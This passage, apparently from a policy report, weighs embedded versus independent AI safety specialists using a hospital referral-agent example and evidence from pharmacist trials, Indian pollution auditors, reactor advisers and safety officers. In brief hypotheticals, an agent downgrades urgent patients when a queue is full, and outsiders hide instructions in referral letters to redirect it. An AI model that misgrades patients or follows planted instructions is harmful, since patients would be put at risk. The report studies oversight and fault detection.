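But outsiders of both kinds lack context. They don't know which urgency grades are unusual for this clinic and have to ask the people they are checking. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an inspector with the right to halt the agent may have formal authority while the hospital's staff keep real authority. An outsider with no stake in the outcome may still approve whatever the manager recommends.

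### Money, careers, friendship and outlook

The simplest kind of capture is financial. The specialist gets a bonus, a fee or a renewed contract for going easy on someone, and the usual remedy is to change who pays the specialist.

Career prospects can capture safety staff even when no one is paying them today. A specialist at the hospital may avoid making enemies at the vendor because they hope to work there, probably for better pay. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce this problem by barring staff from moving to the other side for a year or two, but they also make the original job less attractive. Career hopes don't always encourage silence, since a vendor might want to hire the person who found its worst fault.

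Friendship can influence safety specialists even when they have nothing to gain. A specialist who eats lunch with the clerks may hesitate to report a misuse case, knowing that the report will get one of them disciplined. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people in their social networks.

A shared outlook is the hardest kind of distortion to correct. After two years of hearing about waiting times, the specialist may sincerely believe that a faster service justifies misgrading a few patients. A reward for reporting faults would not help then, because the specialist would no longer regard the downgrades as faults. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency. An executive at the institution mistook an employee of the bank's regulator, which kept staff on site, for a member of the visiting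 team. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

One anecdote can't show how common this is, and Kwak admits that capture of this kind is very hard to prove, since people can always give other reasons for their beliefs. He concedes this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), after critics raised it. Laboratory experiments do show that people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In one field experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned the platoons at random.

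Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, studied whether supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities shared the financial industry's outlook. The supervisors had worked in the industry for an average of 4.9 years before joining. Those with longer industry careers were somewhat more likely to identify with the industry, for instance by saying "we" when they talked about it, and those who identified with it scored lower on task performance. Both scores came from the same questionnaire, in which supervisors rated their own performance by guessing what their boss would say. The survey didn't measure whether anyone had treated a bank leniently. The findings are suggestive, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much candor it would lose by hiring its specialist from an AI company.

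### Norms, liability and reputation

The models leave out much of what keeps people honest. Veltrop and de Haan also asked supervisors how strongly they identified with their own profession. Among those who identified strongly with it, identifying with the industry was no longer associated with lower performance. This supports building a profession for embedded staff, so that they have colleagues elsewhere whose respect they want to keep. Kwak notes a related view from the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who think that agency staff care more about advancement, good work and professional norms than about ideology. Nurses and doctors who become clinical informatics liaisons bring such norms and a license they could lose, while AI safety specialists have no comparable license.

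Liability gives the hospital a reason to want bad news early. If a patient dies after a downgrade that the specialist knew about, the hospital may face a lawsuit, and its lawyers will read the specialist's emails. But liability that depends on what people knew can also make them avoid finding out about problems or writing them down. Aghion and Tirole discuss legal scholars who would tie liability to real authority. Under that approach, a parent company with few subsidiaries would be liable for more of the harm they cause, because it has more time to watch each one. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose engineer settles most of the hospital's decisions should carry more liability than one that only supplies software.

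Reputation should matter most to large vendors. If hiding a fault protects a $2 million contract but carries a 5% chance of losing $100 million in business elsewhere, the expected loss is $5 million, more than the contract is worth. The vendor's top managers should then want the engineer to speak up. The account's manager may not, if their bonus depends on the contract and others would bear most of the $100 million loss. Concern for reputation also discourages hiding a fault only when the fault might come to light. A wrong urgency grade that nobody outside the hospital can recognize is unlikely to cost the vendor any business.

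### Independence and local knowledge

Suppose an outside assessor recognizes 20% of the referral agent's faults and reports 95% of those, so the hospital's board hears about 19% of all faults. An embedded specialist recognizes 60%, and would have to hide more than two thirds of those before the board heard about fewer faults than it would from the outsider. Judged by number of faults alone, the specialist's local knowledge can make up for a large loss of candor.

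The count of reported faults is misleading, though, if people hide the worst ones. In Tirole's model, the favors offered for silence grow with the value of concealment, so a specialist might report nine small faults and hide the one that would end the contract. It makes sense for embedded staff to search for faults daily and for an outsider to recheck a sample of the cases in which the hospital or the vendor would have the most to lose. The outsider will lack some context, but the specialist's notes can supply part of it.

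Rotating specialists is the usual remedy for friendship and shared outlook, but each rotation loses local knowledge. To illustrate how the two effects combine, using invented numbers, suppose a new specialist recognizes 20% of faults in the first six months and 60% after that, but reports 95% of recognized faults in the first year, 85% in the second, and ten percentage points fewer each year after.

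| Length of posting | Faults recognized, on average | Faults reported, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 40% | 38% |
| 2 years | 50% | 44.5% |
| 3 years | 53% | 44.7% |
| 5 years | 56% | 41% |

Postings of two or three years work best here, but the differences are small. Rotating staff every year does worse than leaving them in place for five years, because staff who rotate yearly spend half of each posting learning. Shorter postings would work better if candor declined faster.

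Helping specialists learn faster does more than adjusting the length of their postings. If an overlap with the previous specialist cut the learning period to three months, a specialist on a two-year posting would report about 49% of faults, a bigger gain than shortening postings from five years to three. The hospital would have to pay two salaries during the overlap, and the newcomer might pick up the predecessor's views about which faults aren't worth reporting.

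## Controlled trials of placed specialists and independent auditors

The hospital examples so far have used invented numbers, but researchers have tested two of the ideas behind them in workplaces outside AI. One is that placing a specialist among the people doing the work reduces errors. The other is that auditors report more honestly when the people they check don't choose or pay them. The best evidence comes from pharmacists in English general practices and pollution auditors in India.

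### A pharmacist added to computer feedback

General practices in England keep diagnoses and prescriptions on computer, so a program can search for dangerous combinations. Avery, Rodgers and colleagues (2012), in *A pharmacist-led information technology intervention for medication errors (PINCER)*, randomly divided 72 practices, with 480,942 patients, into two groups. Both groups received computer-generated feedback on patients at risk. Each practice in one group also had a pharmacist, who agreed on a plan with the staff and then, according to the University of Nottingham (2015), worked there for up to three days a week over 12 weeks. The pharmacist called patients in for blood tests or prescription reviews, and looked for the causes of errors in the practice's routines.

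Both groups received the feedback, so the difference between them shows what the pharmacist added beyond the information alone. But the design can't separate the pharmacist's expertise from up to 36 extra days of labor, and a clerk with the same list might have arranged many of the same blood tests.

The researchers measured three kinds of error after the pharmacists' work ended. The reductions below are in the odds of an error, compared with feedback alone. When an error is rare, the reduction in its odds is close to the reduction in the number of patients affected.

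| Error | Reduction at 6 months (95% confidence interval) | At 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient with a history of stomach ulcers, without a drug to protect the stomach | 42% (11% to 62%) | 9%, not statistically significant |
| Beta-blocker, a heart drug that can trigger asthma attacks, for a patient with asthma | 27% (9% to 42%) | 22% |
| Certain heart and blood pressure drugs for a patient of 75 or older, without a blood test in the past 15 months | 49% (22% to 66%) | Still reduced |

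For example, if 6% of ulcer patients in the feedback-only practices had the painkiller error, the six-month figure would mean about 3.6% did in the practices with a pharmacist. For all the errors together, the reduction shrank from 29% at six months to 22% at twelve. Some of the benefit outlasted the placement, but the painkiller result is a reason to doubt that the benefits of short engagements, such as AWS's 45-day cycles, would last.

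The pharmacists were fairly cheap, with a 95% chance of being cost-effective if the health service would pay £75 for each error avoided at six months, or £85 at twelve. The project's final report, *PINCER trial* (Avery, Rodgers and colleagues, 2010), also compared practices in the trial with practices outside it. Most of the improvement in the feedback-only group seems to have been part of a national trend, so the feedback itself probably achieved little. This finding is relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards that leave customers to investigate flags themselves.

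The results look less secure after a reanalysis by Hemming, Chilton and colleagues (2012), *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*. The original analysis counted only patients with records both before and after the intervention. When they added the other patients, the estimated reduction in beta-blocker errors fell from 27% to 12%, with an interval that included no effect. Combining the data with forecasts from 15 experts made little difference because the trial was so large. They concluded that only the reduction in missed blood tests was unequivocal, although the evidence on the other two errors still suggested a benefit.

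### Wider use of the pharmacist program

Between 2015 and 2017, health authorities in the East Midlands of England introduced PINCER at 370 of 393 practices. The authorities employed the pharmacists, so the practices being checked did not control the pharmacists' pay. Rodgers, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-up a pharmacist-led information technology intervention (PINCER) to reduce hazardous prescribing*, tracked 11 kinds of hazardous prescription and found 17% fewer at six months (a fall from about 27 to 22 for every 1,000 patients at risk) and 15% fewer at twelve months.

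The reduction was smaller than in the trial, and the evidence for it is weaker. Rodgers and colleagues had wanted to randomize the order in which practices received the program, but couldn't because the authorities had to fit the program into their annual work plans. The researchers instead compared each practice with its own past and adjusted for the general trend toward safer prescribing. They had twelve-month data from only 70 practices, although these resembled the rest.

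The pharmacists did best where a doctor could correct the problem by adding a drug to protect the stomach, and prescriptions linked to stomach and bowel bleeding fell by 24%. Beta-blocker prescriptions for patients with asthma did not fall, and prolonged use of antipsychotics in patients with dementia was higher at twelve months than expected from the earlier trend. Rodgers and colleagues suggest that doctors are reluctant to stop a drug that seems to help the patient. A hospital manager might similarly accept an extra sign-off on the referral agent's work but resist switching off an agent that has shortened waiting times.

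The National Health Service introduced PINCER across England from 2018. By June 2021, 41% of practices (2,817) had used it, according to the Health Foundation's *Scale up, replication and licensing of the PINCER intervention*. Among 1,677 practices with follow-up data, the number of patients at risk on the bleeding measures fell by 32.7%. There was no comparison group, so this figure includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. In a related program at 43 practices in Salford, which Rodgers and colleagues also discuss, the reductions were 28% after 24 weeks and 41% after a year. The direction of the effect is consistent across these programs, but its size varies a lot.

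The expected reduction in injuries is harder to demonstrate than the reduction in risky prescriptions. *Interventions to Address Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing for Older Primary Care Patients*, a review of many kinds of prescribing program, pooled 22 trials and found 5% fewer patients admitted to hospital (interval 11% fewer to 2% more). Programs that, like PINCER, were based on explicit criteria did better, with 12% fewer admissions (interval 3% to 20% fewer). Across 47 trials, the reduction in deaths was not statistically significant.

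### A pharmacist on intensive-care rounds

The PINCER pharmacists mostly corrected prescriptions that a computer had already flagged. Leape and colleagues (1999), in *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, studied a pharmacist who could step in before the patient received the drug. The senior pharmacist joined the morning rounds of an intensive-care unit at a large teaching hospital in Boston, stayed for questions and was on call for the rest of the day.

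The researchers read the records of 275 randomly selected patients and counted drug injuries that better prescribing would have prevented. They compared the unit before and after the pharmacist arrived, and compared it with a coronary care unit that had no such pharmacist.

| Unit | Injuries per 1,000 patient-days, before (95% confidence interval) | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care, with the pharmacist | 10.4 (7 to 14) | 3.5 (1 to 5) |
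| Coronary care, without the pharmacist | 10.9 (6 to 16) | 12.4 (8 to 17) |

The rate fell by 66% in intensive care and stayed roughly level in coronary care, so a hospital-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation. PubMed, the medical database, labels the study a randomized trial, which is misleading because the researchers randomly selected which patients' records to read, not which unit got the pharmacist. Because only one unit got the pharmacist, any other change there between 1993 and 1995, such as a new senior doctor, could account for part of the fall.

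Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations on drug orders. The pharmacist did not need the authority to stop an order, perhaps because it is easy for a doctor to change one before the patient has had the drug.

Later studies mostly had similar results. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, tested the idea on general medical wards in Detroit. *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003) reports a 78% reduction in preventable injuries there. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, found fewer prescribing errors and less related harm in the Netherlands, where pharmacists' work on wards was less established. Dawoud (2018) reviewed 18 randomized trials of pharmacists caring for acutely ill hospital patients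 and found that their regular involvement shortened stays by an average of 1.7 days.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a much stronger reason to hide problems than the pharmacists did, because each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court has required yearly audits from factories with high pollution potential since 1996. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. But taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyze them cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

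Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles, and randomly selected about half for a package of changes lasting two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
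- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the old system, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. For fine particles in the air, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges found 59% of readings over the limit.

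The new system cut the gap between reported and measured compliance by 23 percentage points (95% interval roughly 16 to 31), from 29 points to about 5. Some auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. So the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. For anyone hiring embedded staff, this suggests that candor depends heavily on the terms of the job, and that choosing honest people may not be enough.

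Pollution was also lower under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was mainly in water pollution. One common measure of it averaged 191 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30, and a fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The overall estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

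The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behavior mainly where the plant could expect a serious penalty. Similarly, a vendor is unlikely to act on the findings of a hospital's specialist if the hospital never does.

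The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. It began for all auditors under the new system at once, so something else that changed for those plants at the same time could explain the rise. The parts also depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no rechecks could take the money and keep misreporting, and one who faced rechecks but still needed the plant's business might keep protecting it. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might begin colluding with auditors over a longer period.

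The Gujarat auditors resembled third-party assessors more than embedded staff, since they spent only about a day at each plant in each of three seasons. The experiment supports the theory that dependence discourages people from reporting problems, but it did not test how daily contact would have affected the auditors.

### How far the results carry over to AI

PINCER's researchers knew which errors they wanted to prevent before they began. Computers can also count these errors on a large scale. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* applied 13 PINCER measures to the records of 56.8 million patients. Someone who checks a flagged patient's record can usually confirm quickly whether the prescription is a mistake.

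The hospital's referral agent downgraded urgent cases whenever the nurses' queue was full. Nobody had listed this fault, so no program was searching for it, and the specialist found it by tracing individual cases after a clinic complained. Once someone has described such a fault, a program can count it every day, and the specialist's work becomes much more like the work in PINCER. PINCER is therefore good evidence that a placed specialist gets known problems corrected, but it provides little evidence about how quickly one would discover new problems. None of the three main studies measured detection lag.

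The intensive-care pharmacist's work was closer to discovery, since the pharmacist had to recognize when an order was wrong for a particular patient. But pharmacists train for years to learn which drugs and doses are dangerous, and most mistakes they see have happened many times before. Knowledge of how AI agents fail is much newer, and a model update can make some of it obsolete.

AI failures can also be harder to confirm than factory emissions. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check a reading by going back to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Someone who reruns a referral letter may get a different answer from the agent, and two experienced nurses may disagree about the right grade. People who misuse the agent can also adapt to the checks, a problem pharmacists don't face when they look for prescribing errors. An outsider who hides instructions in letters can rewrite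 the instructions as soon as the hospital blocks one version.

The weak effect of feedback alone in PINCER may be the result that carries over best to AI deployment. Staff at a busy hospital are no more likely to have time for a list of AI alerts than staff at a general practice had for a list of risky prescriptions. The Gujarat findings about pay should carry over too, as long as someone can recheck enough of the work to catch false reports.

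### A trial at organizations that use AI

A comparable AI trial could recruit hospitals that use the same referral agent and randomly assign each to one of three groups for a year.

| Group | What the hospital gets | Who chooses and pays the specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts only | Logs, automatic alerts and written advice | No specialist |
| Hospital's specialist | The same, plus a specialist on site | The hospital |
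| Independent specialist | The same, plus a specialist on site | The trial's organizers assign one at random, a common fund pays, and outsiders recheck a fifth of the specialist's work |

Comparing the hospitals that hire a specialist with those that get only alerts would measure the effect of the specialist, as in PINCER. Comparing the two kinds of specialist would measure the effect of independence, including the effect of the rechecks. A fourth group could get the same hours from an ordinary IT employee, which would separate the effect of expertise from that of extra labor.

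The number of faults each hospital reports would be a poor outcome measure, because specialists should find more faults and so make their hospitals look worse. Nobody knows when an undiscovered fault began, so the organizers could instead plant faults and time how long someone able to act on them takes to recognize them. They might hide an instruction in a letter about an invented patient, ask a clerk to open an invented psychiatric file without a work reason, or run a test copy of the agent that downgrades invented patients when the queue is full. A few senior people at each hospital would need to know in advance, so that a planted fault never delays a real patient's care.

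Planted faults also make the trial small enough to be practical. A standard approximation for the number of hospitals needed in each group is:

hospitals per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)² × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

Here p and q are the shares of planted faults that the two groups find within 30 days, and m is the number of faults planted at each hospital. r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly faults at the same hospital tend to be found or missed together. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

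Suppose the organizers plant ten faults at each hospital, r is 0.2, and a specialist raises the share found from 30% to 50%. The trial needs 26 hospitals per group, or 78 in all, close to PINCER's 72 practices. Detecting a further rise from 50% to 60% because of independence would take 108 per group. If the organizers waited for real disasters instead, and a specialist cut the yearly risk of one from 5% to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 hospitals per group.

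Planted faults test only for problems the organizers have thought of, so the trial would need a second measure. Nurses from elsewhere, who don't know which group a hospital is in, could regrade a random sample of its real referrals. The organizers should also record false alarms, waiting times and how long each hospital halted the agent, since a specialist could find every fault by stopping the agent constantly. To measure candor, they could check how many of the planted faults that a specialist found reached the hospital's board and the developer.

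Measuring the comparison hospitals could change how they behave. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a recheck, apparently because they realized someone might be checking. Staff at an alerts-only hospital who discover one planted letter may start looking for more. The alerts-only hospitals would also benefit if a specialist elsewhere reported a real fault and the developer fixed it for every customer. Both effects would make specialists look less useful than they are. Planting faults that a developer can't fix centrally, such as a clerk opening the wrong file, would reduce the second effect.

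Recruitment would have to start early. The East Midlands authorities couldn't randomize because their work plans followed the financial year. Hospitals would probably need to agree to random assignment before they budget for the post.

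## On-site safety staff in other industries

Nobody has run such a trial for AI, but hospitals, reactors, building sites, factories and banks have had safety staff or inspectors on site for decades. These staff were rarely assigned at random, so the evidence is harder to interpret than the results of the pharmacist and auditor trials. A careful firm may hire a safety officer and also buy better equipment, and the officer then gets credit for the equipment's effects. A firm with a bad record may hire an officer because of its accidents, which makes the officer look ineffective. But long records also capture changes that a short trial would miss, such as an organization giving its safety officer other duties ten years after creating the post.

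### Infection-control nurses

In the 1960s, US hospitals began setting up programs to track the infections patients caught there and to change the routines that spread them. In the early 1970s the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, started a large study, known as SENIC, of whether the programs worked. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, the researchers surveyed every US hospital about its program in 1976 and reviewed more than 339,000 patient records from 338 randomly selected hospitals to find out who had caught an infection.

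Hospitals cut their infection rates by about 32% if their programs had all of the following:

- strong efforts both to track infections and to control them
- at least one full-time infection-control practitioner, usually a nurse, for every 250 beds
- a doctor trained in infection control
- for surgical wounds, reports to the surgeons on their patients' infection rates

*The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley et al., 1985) reports that infections rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976 in hospitals without effective infection control programs. A hospital whose infection rate stayed level over that period was therefore doing better than the hospitals without effective programs.

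SENIC's use of patient records is an important strength. If the researchers had relied on the hospitals' own counts, the most diligent programs could have looked the worst because they found more infections. A trial of AI specialists in hospitals would have the same problem if it counted reported faults.

The main weakness is that the hospitals, though sampled at random, chose for themselves whether to have a program. A hospital that paid for a nurse and a trained doctor may also have had cleaner wards or more bedside staff. The study also can't show how much of the 32% was due to the nurse, because the nurse was one part of a package, and the parts that mattered differed by type of infection.

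Relias Media's *APIC seeks new staffing formula as ICP duties continue to expand* traces the staffing ratio, long used as a benchmark, to a CDC pilot project in the 1960s, before SENIC began. The ratio is therefore better understood as a level of staffing that seemed to work than as the best of many levels tested. A hospital can't simply copy it for AI, because an AI safety specialist's workload depends on how many systems the hospital runs and how often they change, which the number of beds doesn't measure. The article also quotes an infection-control specialist who points out that bedside staff carry out the precautions, so a shortage of ward nurses can undo the work of a fully staffed infection-control department.

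In the mid-1970s, only 0.2% of hospitals had infection control programs that were effective against all four major types of infection. Haley and colleagues estimated that programs were preventing about 120,000 of the nation's roughly 2 million hospital infections a year (6%), and that another 520,000 could be prevented if every hospital adopted an effective program.

In 1976 the main US accreditation body began requiring hospitals to have an infection-control program. By 1983 hospitals were doing much more to track and control infections, but CDC reports that their programs could still prevent only an estimated 9% of them. Many programs lacked enough practitioners, lacked a trained doctor or did not report infection rates to surgeons. The accreditation rule may have helped to spread programs, but it did not ensure that they were effective. A rule requiring every hospital to name an AI safety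 specialist could similarly get the post filled without preventing much harm.

In 1985 prices, a program cost about $60,000 per 250 beds, or $243 million for all US hospitals, while hospital infections cost about $4 billion. Programs therefore paid for themselves if they prevented about 6% of infections, and at 32% they would have saved more than five times their cost. Hospitals had a strong reason to want those savings because, under the payment system of the time, they bore nearly all the cost of an infection. A hospital whose referral agent downgrades a heart patient may bear a much smaller share of the loss, since much of the harm falls on the patient.

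Later studies placed staff closer to patients, but most were small. In one surgical intensive-care unit, a quality nurse was present on 30% of days over 20 months. *CLABSI rates decrease with presence of unit quality nurse* (Becker's ASC) reports that bloodstream infections fell from 5 to 1.5 per 1,000 central lines (tubes placed in a large vein), a drop of about 11 infections in total. With only one unit and so few infections, chance or another change on the unit could explain part of the drop.

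Other hospitals gave some ward nurses extra training and made them their wards' contacts for infection control. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* reviewed studies of these "link nurses". At a Japanese hospital, the monthly rate of a drug-resistant infection fell from 6.3% to 5.0%, and at a Chinese one, hand hygiene compliance rose from 50% to 83%. Neither study had a comparison group. Hospitals often start such programs when infection rates are unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

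### Engineers in the reactor control room

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the operators misread what was happening. More than two hours later, the supervisor of the next shift arrived and recognized that the valve might be open. Part of the reactor's core had melted by the end of the accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactors to have a shift technical adviser, an engineer who would help the operators work out what was going wrong in an emergency. The advisers were also supposed to study how the plant ran from day to day. They could advise the shift supervisor but not give orders. The NRC (1981) warned that many plants had not properly defined the advisers' duties or their working relationship with the supervisors.

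A 1985 policy gave plants two options. The NRC preferred the first, in which one of the senior operators on each shift would have an engineering or science degree and act as the adviser when needed. This person would know the plant thoroughly and already have the crew's trust. The second was an adviser who had no other role on the shift but was supposed to take an active part in its routine work.

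In *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, Partlow (1992) gave a plant operator the results of the NRC staff's May 1991 survey of the plants. Thirty-two reactors used only the dual role, and 79 had a dedicated adviser. At 20 of those 79, the adviser was on call and spent much of the time outside the control room. Some were on call for 24 hours at a stretch and had a place to sleep at the plant. They generally had to reach the control room within ten minutes of a problem starting, but they arrived without having watched it develop. At 15 reactors, the advisers did not participate significantly in the shift's routine work. Many plants trained them separately from the crews, and staff at several plants seemed to have little confidence in them.

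The letter was about the Vermont Yankee plant, where the company wanted its adviser to lead the fire brigade during a fire, arguing that this made the best use of the adviser's knowledge. NRC staff replied that a fire could cause the kind of reactor trouble that the adviser was there to diagnose. They took no further action because they were already reviewing the whole policy.

Plants also gave advisers other jobs. After lightning knocked out the normal telephones at the Yankee-Rowe plant in June 1991, the shift supervisor sent the adviser elsewhere to call the plant manager. A hospital could easily do something similar with its AI specialist, whose computer skills would be useful during any IT failure, including one the referral agent caused.

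The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) examined 17 serious events at reactors between 1990 and 1992. Small teams interviewed staff and collected records at each plant, usually over one to three days. The study concluded that the dual role, which the NRC had preferred in 1985, made some crews perform worse. When a senior operator switched to advising, the remaining senior staff had too much to do. At the Dresden plant, the person who normally ran the control room became the adviser, then spent much of the event on the phone notifying officials. Dual-role advisers also sometimes lacked what the study calls "fresh eyes", because they had taken part in the decisions they now had to question.

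The report gives several examples of people who noticed or helped to solve a problem because they had not been involved in it:

| Plant | Who helped | Why that person was there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The next shift's supervisor suspected the stuck valve | Arriving for work |
| Oyster Creek, 1979 | An engineering supervisor noticed abnormal readings 31 minutes after an operator had closed the wrong valves | Walked into the control room |
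| Catawba, 1990 | An engineer helped to diagnose excess pressure in a cooling system | Visiting on an unrelated matter |
| Monticello, 1991 | An operator suggested closing valves to stop the plant from cooling too far | Returning from work elsewhere in the plant |
| Crystal River, 1991 | A manager suggested closing a second valve in line with a faulty one | Overseeing the reactor's startup |

None of these people was a shift technical adviser, although at Crystal River a dedicated adviser was present and trying to diagnose the same problem. The report also describes research on simulated emergencies in which operators never noticed their own diagnostic errors, and other people had to point them out. An operator who presses the wrong button soon sees a result that looks wrong, but one who has misunderstood the situation gets the result they intended, so nothing prompts them to reconsider.

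Some advisers did help. At Diablo Canyon, an adviser told the supervisor that a cooling alarm was probably false because the pumps were running, although the adviser was inexperienced and not a regular member of the crew. The Fort Calhoun crew had a dedicated adviser and responded well to a stuck valve, but it had also practiced its emergency duties and had a separate person to make phone calls.

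NRC warns that the study did not select the events at random and that its analysis is essentially expert opinion. Several of the complaints about the dual role came from plants run by one company, Commonwealth Edison, so the problem may have been how that company organized its control rooms. Monticello had similar trouble under a different company, which is some evidence against this explanation. Because the NRC required advisers everywhere, there were no reactors without them to compare against to see whether advisers prevented accidents.

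For AI, the reviews suggest that an on-site specialist will struggle to be part of the team and also question its assumptions. A specialist who has spent months tuning the referral agent's monitor, for example, will be less likely than others to suspect that the monitor is wrong.

### Safety officers and their paperwork

Safety officers on building sites and in industrial firms are much more common than reactor advisers, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they prevent injuries. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish between "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Filling in a risk assessment for a scaffold is safety work, but it makes the work safer only if someone acts on it, for example by adding a guardrail.

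In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours watching safety professionals at work. The team sorted the work into four kinds: administrative work, which keeps the safety management system running; demonstrated work, which shows outsiders that the organization is safe; social work, which lets people express that they care about safety; and physical work, which changes the workplace itself.

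The safety professionals concentrated on the first three. Provan and colleagues found no work aimed directly at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals often couldn't state an objective for a task, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. The study covered 12 people and had no injury figures, so it can't show that safety officers are ineffective in general. A form or a meeting may also prevent an injury through several steps an observer wouldn't see.

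In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) accepted that some safety work makes a big difference, but said it is very hard to point to a particular risk assessment that did. Provan described a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store. Rae said much of this paperwork exists because a contractor or an inspector will ask to see it.

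*Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from the Safety and Health Innovation Network, describes research that supports this explanation. In one study, regulation made managers more interested in proving compliance, and their safety staff came to focus on protecting the organization from prosecution. In a 2006 Australian survey, safety staff spent much more time on solutions aimed at individuals, such as procedures and protective equipment, than on the design and planning of work. Other researchers found that managers regularly asked safety staff technical questions but rarely consulted them before buying machinery. If a safety officer first sees a machine with an exposed blade after it has been bought, adding a warning sign is much cheaper than replacing the machine.

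AI specialists could easily drift in this direction. A hospital has to answer questionnaires from insurers and regulators, keep a list of its AI systems and record who has completed training. The specialist is the obvious person to do this, and could spend every week on it without looking at any referrals. One way to notice the drift would be to count the changes to the agent's settings, permissions or use that came from the specialist's work each quarter. A year without any such changes would be a bad sign, but the count shouldn't become a target, since anyone can make pointless changes.

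The AI specialist has one advantage over a safety officer, which is that the referral agent's logs record its work whether or not anyone is watching. Rae described crews who repair water pipes by the roadside. Even people from their own company have to phone the supervisor to find them, so a visitor never sees how they work when nobody is visiting. But the logs don't cover everything the clerks do. Field workers at one company told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide, and clerks who know that someone reads the logs may paste letters into an AI tool that the hospital doesn't control, which would leave no record the specialist can read.

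Safety officers usually have little formal authority and depend on persuasion. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, managers find a reasoned case the most effective approach and appeals to rules among the least effective. Yet Australian safety staff often cite rules, typically after persuasion has failed. Danish law requires construction projects to have safety coordinators. These coordinators believe they have a moral duty to stop dangerous work, but also that they need good relationships with the contractors to get anything done. Researchers described them as torn between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser".

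In a more favorable study, based partly on interviews, the Construction Industry Institute lists a full-time safety representative on site among the practices that help a project's owner improve safety. The list also includes choosing safe contractors and writing safety requirements into contracts. An owner who does one of these things probably does the others, so the representative's effect is hard to isolate.

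### Auditors and examiners who come back

Research on safety officers suggests that close contact can make people cautious about causing trouble. Studies of outside inspectors test this more directly, because researchers can compare what different inspectors report about similar sites.

Large retailers and brands have auditors check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labor, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed a large set of these audits from many countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

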